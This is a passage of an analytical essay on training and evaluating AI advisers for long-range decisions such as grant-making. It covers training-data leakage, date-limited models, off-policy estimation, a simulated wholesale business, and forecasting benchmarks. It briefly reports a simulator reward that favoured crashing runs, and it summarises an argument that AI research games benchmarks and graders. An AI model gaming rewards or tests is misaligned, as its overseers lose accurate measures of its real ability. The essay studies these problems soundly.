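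Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, used a separate model that saw neither the question nor the answer to screen web pages for later information. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found later information in only 14 that the ordinary review had passed. Their questions are all dated 1 July 2026 and can't fairly test models trained on later text, so they built a system that can write new questions for any date.

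*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims, checking when each became public, and rebuilding the forecast from only those that were public by the forecast date. This should catch explicit references to later events. It is less clear how well it would handle knowledge that, as Li and colleagues observed, influences a forecast without appearing in the explanation.

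The foundation has one advantage: a small soil project from 2012 is probably barely mentioned in any model's training data. But a current model's training data also shows which fields flourished after 2012. The model would score well by favouring any past application that mentioned neural networks, without learning how to recognise the next such field.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

The surest protection is to use a model trained on no text written after the decision. For two-year outcomes, this means using an old model or building a new one from old text. In December 2026, the latest grants with known outcomes date from December 2024, so the adviser's training data would have to stop by then. Practising on all 800 grants would require training data that stop before 2005, or a series of models with different cutoffs.

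Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built such a series in *DatedGPT*, with twelve small models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. People or current models usually write the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, so these examples can contain later knowledge. To keep it out, the team limited each example to words from a document of the right year, plus a fixed list of connecting words.

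Researchers can use the series to measure the effect of later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had the models rate 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, then compared the ratings with the next day's returns. When each model rated headlines only from the year after its data ended, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a return 0.28 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated the headlines for every year, the figure was 0.33, so later knowledge had made the method look about a sixth better than it was. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) also found a fairly modest effect in forecasting returns from news, but warned that it varies with the model and the task.

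These models are much weaker than current ones. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on forecasting accuracy. The weakness may be mostly due to limited funding. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of up to 4 billion parameters that come close to ordinary models of similar size, and attributes most of the remaining gap to scale. A large developer could presumably do much better, but would have to pay for a separate training run for every cutoff date.

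Much earlier training cutoffs would allow researchers to test forecasts over far longer periods. A model trained only on text from before 1931 could forecast the effects of a 1931 decision over fifty years, and researchers could score the forecast immediately. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931. Its output still included facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, because their filter had missed some later text, which can come from wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. Poor scans are also a problem. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

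In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their scanned books. Their model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a current model about half its size. Some of the difference comes from questions that make little sense in a 1913 context. Even with a better model, someone would have to find thousands of decisions from the period with complete files and reliably recorded outcomes.

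### What the records leave out

Old news works well for practicing forecasting because most events turn out the same way whatever the forecaster predicted. Decisions affect what happens next, so past records show only the results of the choices people actually made. The foundation's files show how 800 funded projects turned out, but not what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. If the new adviser would have funded 400 of those projects and 400 of the rejected ones, the files show outcomes for only half its choices.

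The files can also mislead the adviser about the projects that were funded. Suppose the staff rejected most applications with vague plans but funded a few whose scientists were impressive in interviews, and those projects did well. The files contain the vague plans but not the interviews, so an adviser trained on them would learn that vagueness is a good sign.

Statisticians can fill some of these gaps if the old decisions were partly random. Suppose the foundation once gave 200 teams either a large or a small grant by lottery. Established teams had an 80% chance of a large grant, and new teams had a 20% chance. The foundation now wants to know what the success rate would have been if every team had received a large grant.

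| Teams | Chance of a large grant | Large grants made | Successes with large grants | Successes ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 established | 0.8 | 80 | 56 | 70 |
| 100 new | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 40 |

Of the 100 large grants, 64 succeeded, but 64% is too high an estimate of the success rate if every team got a large grant, because most of the large grants went to established teams, which succeed more often. Dividing each success by the team's chance of getting a large grant corrects for this. A new team with a large grant counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar teams that got small grants. The weighted successes come to 70 for established teams and 40 for new ones, so the estimate is (70 + 40)/200 = 55%.

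This is the inverse-propensity estimator. For n past cases, let Xᵢ describe applicant i, Aᵢ be the action the foundation took and Yᵢ the outcome. Let p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) be the chance that the old policy would take that action for such an applicant, and π(Xᵢ) the action the new policy would take. The estimated value of the new policy is

(1/n) Σ 1[Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ),

where 1[…] is 1 if the two policies agree and 0 if they don't. If the chances are right, the estimate is correct on average. Lee and Kosorok's correction for occasional checks uses the same division.

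The estimate becomes less accurate as the two policies diverge. In this example, the typical error in the estimated success rate of new teams is about 14 percentage points. If their chance of a large grant had been 2% instead of 20%, the typical error would be 45 points, because the estimate would depend on two or three teams, each counted fifty times. An adviser that searched the records for the policy with the highest estimate would tend to pick rare actions that had happened to succeed.

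If the foundation had never given a new team a large grant, p would be 0, and the calculation for new teams would be 0 successes divided by 0, which is undefined. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 35%, if every new team failed, to 85%, if every one succeeded, and a larger archive would not narrow the range. A program that treated the undefined result as 0 would report only the 35%.

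Real grant-making is often close to this extreme. If the staff always fund applications that score above 70 and never fund the rest, every application's chance of funding is 0 or 1, and the records can't be used to evaluate any policy that would have funded a lower-scoring application. The foundation could make future records more useful by drawing lots among applications near the threshold, but it would wait two years for the first results. The method is also unsuitable for long sequences of choices. If a project required ten decisions, and the old human manager had a 50% chance of agreeing with an AI manager on each, only one old project in 1,024 would match the AI's choices throughout.

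The files are therefore least informative about the most original advice. A good forecaster trained on past grants could still give a probability for an entirely new kind of grant, but it would be extrapolating, and there would be no past outcomes to check its forecast against.

### A simulated wholesale business

A simulator can show what would have happened after a different choice. For example, Bansal and colleagues built SMB Bench, a 90-day wholesale simulator. It covers six businesses, each with three versions that look identical to the model on the first day. In the normal version, customers tolerate short deliveries. In the second, they gradually order less. In the third, they also order less, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21.

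The 16 models completed 859 runs, or more than two centuries of trading. On average, only three of them beat the fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A scripted buyer using ordinary trade practices made $10,795, and a program that knew the future made $16,923, so the models had plenty of room to improve.

The models often failed to act on their own notes, about demand as well as lost customers. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand, and in 107 of them it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. Of the 69 runs in which a model linked falling orders to its own short deliveries, only 12 led to full protection within three days. Grok 4.7 made that link in 26 runs, none of which led to full protection in that time.

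The simulator can restart from any morning with the same random events ahead, so the researchers could check whether the models would have done better by acting on their own notes. They looked at 50 cases in which two GPT-6 models had written, after a week of empty shelves, that they needed more stock. The models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the orders the models had noted, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A real wholesaler's accounts couldn't have shown this gain, because they don't record what would have happened if someone had placed those orders.

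#### Practising from the same morning

Bansal and colleagues used the same feature to train Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available model. They picked a morning between day 60 and day 85 of a run by a stronger model, restored the business to that point, and had the model in training finish the quarter four times. Each continuation scored 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. The history and the luck were the same each time, so differences in profit came from the model's choices. With real grants, luck is a large part of why the foundation would need 1,560 outcomes under each policy to detect a five-point improvement.

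Training was brief, with 64 continuations from 16 starting points. The model learned nothing from eight of those points, because at each one it either always lost or always won.

On a business not used in its training, the trained model was steadier, withdrawing protection from customers about once a quarter instead of 5.8 times. Its profit may have improved, but it still lost $4,495 a quarter, while GPT-6 Astra made $1,969 on the same business. The trained model kept its promises to customers but held too little stock to fulfil them cheaply, so it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190.

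On the business the researchers used for development, the trained and untrained models performed too similarly to tell apart. The selection rule they had set in advance favoured the untrained model.

Simulated rewards can also have faults. In a parallel version of the training, the reward was the profit in dollars, and a run that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000. Whenever one of the four continuations crashed, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even if they had done badly. The share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four rounds of training. With the simple win-or-lose score, it stayed at 94% or higher.

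### Preferences that people haven't revealed yet

The simulator is realistic in many respects. Bansal and colleagues fitted hourly demand to public retail data, based prices on US government reports and took storage lives from university guides. But they specified the rule that makes customers order less after short deliveries themselves, and this is the delayed effect the models had to learn about. They also chose which effects to include partly because those effects measurably changed profit.

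In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on why automated AI research may not quickly produce superhuman ability in everything else, Reed (2026) argues that simulations can't replace this kind of knowledge. An AI system practising inside a data centre has no real results to show whether it is improving. Reed adds a more speculative reason, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The only way to learn what people want from a product is to offer it to them and see what they choose. Until they choose, the information doesn't exist, so even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't include it.

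Reed gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. Reed spends weeks planning a strategy for each game, and the other players make it useless within minutes.

Bansal and colleagues found that a single unknown customer preference can determine whether a change raises or lowers profit. On the development business, they changed the model's instructions so that it would protect all customers from the first day and limit how much stock it held. This raised quarterly profit by $10,616 when customers reacted to short deliveries and reduced it by $9,346 when they didn't. If these figures are right, the new instructions raise expected profit only if the chance that customers will react is above 47%. The simulator can be used to calculate that threshold, but finding out whether the chance is above it requires data from real customers.

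The objection is weaker if people's past behaviour already shows the relevant preferences. A wholesaler with several years of accounts could estimate how customers respond to short deliveries and use that estimate in the simulator. Spotify's podcast recommendations are an encouraging example, because the method that did well in simulations based on old listening records also did well with real users. Those records covered the behaviour Spotify wanted to predict, and the company could confirm the result within a few months.

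Reed is more convincing about new products and long periods. Small errors in a simulation can build up as each day's state feeds into the next. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models could predict the course of a simulated business. A conventional statistical model's score fell from 84 at the shortest horizon to 66 at the longest, and GPT-5.2 also got substantially worse. Models trained for the task did better, and the best averaged 87, but they were predicting a computer program with fixed rules.

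The foundation could usefully simulate some parts of its work. Its files show how long projects take to hire people and how often they overspend, so an adviser could practise spotting a late report and deciding what to do about it. A simulator that taught it which projects to fund would also have to model how farmers respond to a planting method nobody has offered them, or whether other scientists adopt a tool that doesn't exist yet. The designers would have to guess at these responses, so the adviser would learn from their guesses.

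## Whether skill on short tasks carries over to long-range decisions

The adviser may not need the practice at choosing grants that past records and simulations would provide. A model that has learned to plan, weigh evidence and check its own work on millions of quick tasks might do the same when it reads a grant application. Researchers call it transfer when skill learned on one kind of task carries over to another kind that the training didn't include. If transfer is strong, the foundation's adviser will improve whenever developers release a better general model, even if nobody trains it on grants.

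### The case for general problem-solving

Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes transfer as the main research bet of the leading AI laboratories. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of artificial settings, hoping the models will learn general skills such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

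One common doubt about this plan is that models in training need about a million times as many examples as people do, by Patel's estimate. Optimists reply that developers can train a model once for billions of uses, and that models already learn quickly from what a user shows them within a session. Another common doubt is that a model forgets the session when it ends. Optimists reply that if a session could hold six months of work, the model could learn a job much as a new employee does. An adviser of this kind could read all 800 of the foundation's old files before each round without further training.

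Some advocates, several of whom Reed quotes, expect AI to take over AI research and then improve at everything else soon afterwards. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, forecasts systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task within a year of the full automation of coding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks such progress could allow 50 to 100 years of advances in biology within a decade. On this view, the foundation would get an excellent adviser long before it had enough grant outcomes to train one.

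### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel doubts that practice on checkable tasks will be enough for long-range decisions. Winning a court case, building a company and getting a candidate elected have clear results, but those can take months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which choice won it. Current training methods need that kind of repetition because models learn so little from each example.

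Patel says it is an open empirical question how well skills transfer, and he offers one hint that transfer is limited. Amodei told him that a model may get worse if its developers train it on short stretches of text and then use it on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this. Amodei's remark is also weak evidence about grants, because it concerns how much text a model can handle, not how late the results arrive.

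Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise. As evidence, he describes a supplier of training tasks to the laboratories, where an engineer spends about a week on each task to correct a single weakness noticed in a leading model. If skills carried over easily from one task to another, this piecemeal work should be less necessary.

Reed also points out that most written material about a job describes the work but doesn't contain it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work. For most other jobs, he compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help much if there were no relevant examples.

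Reed therefore argues that researchers inside a data centre, human or artificial, can raise scores on the tests they have but can't tell whether a new model has improved at anything those tests miss. He says that software maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. He expects automated AI research to keep raising scores faster than real ability, and he doesn't think simulated practice can fix this.

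Suppose automated researchers produce two new advisers, one of which is slightly better at choosing grants. However intelligent the researchers were, they couldn't tell which adviser was better without years of outcomes, so they would have to choose by some quicker test. This part of Reed's argument is hard to answer, but it concerns measuring improvement. The adviser that does better on the quick test may also choose better grants, even if nobody can measure the gain.

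### Replies to the sceptics

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz collects several people's replies to an earlier essay by Patel and adds his own. Patel had argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back for years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. His argument works well for jobs in which workers soon see how things went, but a grant officer, like an AI system doing the same job, can't see that for two years.

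Mowshowitz replies that most long tasks consist of short ones that somebody can check. Preparing a tax return means finding receipts, sorting expenses and filling in forms, and a model can practise each of these separately. Much of a grant recommendation can also be split into such tasks, but forecasting whether the project will succeed cannot.

Patel put the chance that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032 at 50%. In reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expects automated coding to speed up the research needed. Reed answers that researchers can't tell which learning method is best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems.

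Patel has since suggested that by the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, its developers would train the underlying model to respond as the experienced copy did at the end of the week. For a grant adviser, a thumbs up after a week would still be an opinion about the advice, but wide use would at least relieve the shortage of cases. An adviser serving 1,000 similar foundations would see 40,000 grants a year, so it could gather in about a month the 3,120 needed to compare two policies, though it would then have to wait two years for the results.

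### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Forecasting directly tests whether skill transfers. Most AI forecasters run on general language models. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* contrasts these with older systems, which developers trained on data about the thing they were predicting. Some developers train general models on resolved events, but good forecasts from a model without that training suggest that skill has carried over from other work.

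The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The superforecasters and the newest models answered entirely different questions, so the Institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. Its post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explained this adjustment and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

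Parity seems to have come somewhat sooner. In July 2026 the Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, generates search queries, gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to one side 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

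A small difference could go undetected, so these figures don't prove equality. The Institute also says it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally do better when they work in teams and revise often. Many of the questions also suit a computer. Even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on figures that anyone can look up.

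Metaculus has since compared bots with people forecasting at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points. The latest gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935), although the top four individual forecasters were all people. So the old human baseline probably doesn't explain most of the July result.

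A stronger objection is that forecasters may do well on market questions mainly by copying the current market price, which they can see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment asks whether newer systems add anything of their own. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it after correction for multiple tests. The foundation's grants have no market price, so an adviser that mostly relied on prices would lose its best source of information.

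AI systems also do well on dataset questions, which have no such price to copy. In August 2026 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people, changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives models' success with important open problems in mathematics as one reason. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support the same conclusion. General ability seems to carry over to forecasts of events a few weeks or months away.

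#### From weeks to years

Far less is known about how well AI systems forecast over longer periods. ForecastBench ranks a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. Good Judgment notes in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved by early 2026 were mostly short-range ones with plenty of data.

A 2015 study of human forecasters by Barbara Mellers and colleagues is encouraging. According to Hindustan Times, it found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems may have a similarly long-lasting advantage, but they could also match people at short range by reading more news, which helps less when the relevant news is two years away.

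The share-price study described earlier was less encouraging. According to *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, GPT-5.6 scored 38.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 36.2 in the most recent test period, while simply predicting that recent price movements would continue scored 42.5. A much smaller model trained on past returns also did better than both GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so training on the task helped more than a great deal of general ability. The forecasts covered no more than about six months, and the researchers had selected cases in which the available evidence supported what later happened.

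Strong forecasters can also have weaknesses that matter for grants. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) asked expert forecasters to review 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24, often about leaders' incentives or whether they would carry out their stated plans. In one case, the agent treated a Nigerian university union's threat of a total strike as a commitment. It gave a 72% chance of a strike lasting at least a week, while a more accurate system gave 30%. The union settled. A grant adviser with this fault might put too much trust in applicants' promises.

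A grant also differs from a tournament question because the foundation needs to know what will happen *if* it funds a project. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the Institute thought that AI was still behind the best people but expect gradual improvement, and they are preparing a new test.

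Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about the effect of a decision. Suppose 80% of the teams that receive a grant will succeed, but 75% of those teams would have succeeded with money from elsewhere. A forecast of 80% would be accurate, although the grants raised the success rate by only 5 percentage points. A tournament that scores forecasts against what happened would not test whether the adviser knew this.

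### Choosing among technology ventures

The closest published test to choosing grants used crowdfunding projects, in which inventors ask the public for money to make a product. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter and had begun after the models' training data ended. Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries and predicted which project in each pair would raise more, judging every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers shared the same task, and three investors with business degrees each ranked all 30 projects.

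| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The models clearly beat the managers, but the gap between the best model and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The models also did well on a second set of 26 projects, though with somewhat lower correlations and no people for comparison.

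The managers were much better at picking the top projects than at ranking all of them. The five they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. The managers' mistakes were mostly in ranking mediocre projects against one another. A foundation that hopes for a few great successes should care more about how well the top picks do than about the accuracy of the overall ranking.

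Csaszar and colleagues also compared 19 models' results with their scores on standard tests. Models that did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tended to predict the projects better. Coding scores had no significant relationship with success. With so few models this is only suggestive, but broad reasoning seems to have carried over better than coding skill, which may not spread to other tasks as widely as some people expect.

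The main limitation is that the outcome is the amount raised on Kickstarter, where backers decide within weeks, usually from the same kind of description that the models read. Predicting that amount is like predicting which applications the foundation's staff will want to fund. Whether the inventor can then make the product is a separate question, and the earlier experiment with research ideas showed how different the answers can be. Csaszar and colleagues say that longer periods and more novel projects still need testing.

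### When more capable models forecast worse

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a kind of long-range forecast on which models with greater general ability do worse. They had models forecast quantities in a computer strategy game, such as a civilisation's treasury or population, at seven distances into the future. They then compared forecast quality with each model's position on an index of general ability. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest distance, meaning that more capable models forecast better, and −0.42 at the longest.

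Models had to give a range of possible values instead of a single probability. Merrill and colleagues scored these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the result will be z or less, and y is the actual result, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. In effect, CRPS calculates a Brier score for every possible threshold and adds them all up.

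Suppose the foundation asks two advisers how many farmers will be using a new planting method in two years. The actual number turns out to be 100.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 100 farmers | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of a larger number | 10% for 1,000 | 5% for 10,000 |
| Brier score for "more than 500 farmers" | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| CRPS | 0.01 × 900 = 9 | 0.0025 × 9,900 ≈ 25 |

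Adviser B looks better on the yes-or-no question but has a much worse CRPS, because CRPS also counts how far away the mistaken possibility was. The same thing happened in the game. More capable models had better Brier scores on its yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45. They also did better when Merrill and colleagues took the ranges for quantities that could fall sharply and converted them into yes-or-no forecasts, so a benchmark that used only Brier scores would not have revealed the problem.

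More capable models were better at detecting fast growth, and they raised their estimates of the highest plausible values in response. When growth stopped, these upper estimates were far too high, while the lower estimates had hardly changed.

#### Epidemics and straight lines

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission and cases fell. Models saw 60 steps of the rising phase as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between ability and forecast quality. In a second set of series, values rose in a straight line before a similar drop, and more capable models tended to forecast better, with a correlation of +0.61. The problem therefore appears when a fall follows accelerating growth, and a sudden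 fall alone doesn't cause it.

They then tried real data, again without telling the models what the numbers were.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
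| Recent US influenza seasons | Within a season | +0.14 (could be chance) |

House prices and hyperinflation are the only cases here that cover years. Merrill and colleagues chose them because they knew the growth trend had broken, so these cases can't show how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence of its frequency because they include every usable season, but they extend only 20 weeks.

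Telling the models what they were forecasting sometimes helped. For Covid-19, it changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, it made no difference, although the models usually recognised the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazil's prices but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

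More capable models did better on straight-line growth and on game quantities that rarely fell, so the result doesn't mean that they are generally worse at long-range forecasting. The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently, although in a separate experiment with Llama models, both larger size and additional training made the errors worse. CRPS also gives great weight to a few enormous errors. This is appropriate if the foundation would act on such forecasts, but less so if someone would notice that they were absurd.

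When the adviser forecasts only whether a grant will succeed, the evidence from yes-or-no questions is more relevant, and it favours capable models. The danger is greater when the adviser predicts how large a success will be. A project whose users double every month for six months has the growth pattern that caused trouble, and choosing the model with the best Brier score wouldn't protect the foundation.

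### How well people forecast over years

People made long-range forecasts long before AI systems did, but few of those forecasts are useful as evidence. Open Philanthropy notes that many were too vague to score, or were about quantities that nobody measured reliably afterwards.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also predicted changes to national borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others (lower is better). Specialists in border disputes scored 0.097, no better than the 0.092 of non-specialists.

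Tetlock and colleagues also found that, as the time range lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on the border questions. Accuracy lasted longer where expertise helped. This suggests that short-range results may be some evidence of long-range skill within the same subject, so the foundation should check its adviser's early forecasts separately for each field.

The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the nuclear list acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had also acquired them, but disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war had occurred. Forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions, so more careful work might have produced better results.

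Long-range forecasting also requires a skill that short questions barely test. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 2% monthly chance that a project will lose its lead scientist becomes a 38% chance over two years. Tetlock and colleagues describe a well-established tendency to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. An adviser could forecast each month well and still badly misjudge the risk over the whole project. A model can easily do this calculation, but it assumes a constant monthly risk, and the real risk may change.

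#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger study covers periods closer to the foundation's two years. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about dangers to humanity and related trends. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

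The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend rule.

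Superforecasters and experts made some of their largest errors by misjudging how fast technology would progress. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and experts gave 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress on hydrogen from renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 or less per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

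Matching superforecasters over a few weeks is therefore weaker evidence of skill at choosing grants than it sounds. Over a few years, even the best forecasters may offer little more than a trend line does, at least on slow-changing quantities like many in this tournament. An unproven project often has no trend to extend, so the foundation can't simply use the trend extrapolation that beat these forecasters.

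The tournament also showed almost no relationship between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of risks up to 2100. Accurate short-range forecasters therefore didn't share a view of the distant future that others could adopt. This result can't show whether their skill carries over, because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100.

The next group of questions from the tournament resolves in 2030. Comparable evidence about AI could arrive sooner. Some AI systems matched superforecasters in July 2026, and a two-year forecast made by one of them that month would resolve in July 2028, several months before the foundation learns how its 2027 grants turned out.

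## Human judgement when it is the only check

Until outcomes are known, the foundation may have only its own staff to judge the adviser's recommendations. Its grants officers accept each recommendation or send it back, and a developer could use their decisions to train the next version. Whether that training helps depends on how well the officers judge projects and on what an AI system learns when its goal is to win their approval.

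### When experience makes people better judges

In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists from opposing schools of thought, published a joint account of when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan and still made good decisions. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he knew who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

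Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the present case brings back what a person learned from earlier ones. It becomes reliable under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular, so that signs a person could notice are reliably connected to what happens next.
2. The person has a chance to learn those signs, through long practice with feedback that is both rapid and unambiguous.

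Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests did, using signs that hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Grants officers may partly meet the first condition, but they fail the second. An officer who handled all 40 grants a year for twenty years would see 800 outcomes, each two years late. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and people who select staff. Of these jobs, admissions and staff selection are the most like grant-making.

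A person can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An officer who is good at spotting unrealistic budgets may feel just as sure about which projects will succeed. That confidence is poor evidence of accuracy, because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together. A fluent recommendation in which every paragraph supports the same conclusion could therefore make an officer confident in a wrong decision.

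Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting impossible. That now looks too strong, since nuclear specialists in a study by Tetlock and colleagues did better than other forecasters over periods of up to 25 years. But the specialists differed from the others in what they knew about the subject, and the study doesn't show that they had learned anything from experience of forecasting.

When the available information only weakly predicts the outcome, simple statistical rules are often more accurate than people. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The rules were more accurate in 63 and people in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. Lewis Goldberg used the diagnoses of 29 clinicians to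 build a statistical model of each one. On new patients, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

So an adviser trained to imitate the officers could judge better than they do without ever seeing an outcome, because it wouldn't have their day-to-day inconsistency. But it would still repeat any mistake they always make.

### Kind and wicked settings

Experience can also teach people the wrong lesson. In the early 20th century, a New York doctor became known for recognising typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, before other symptoms appeared. The doctor didn't wash between patients and was infecting them, so the predictions kept coming true.

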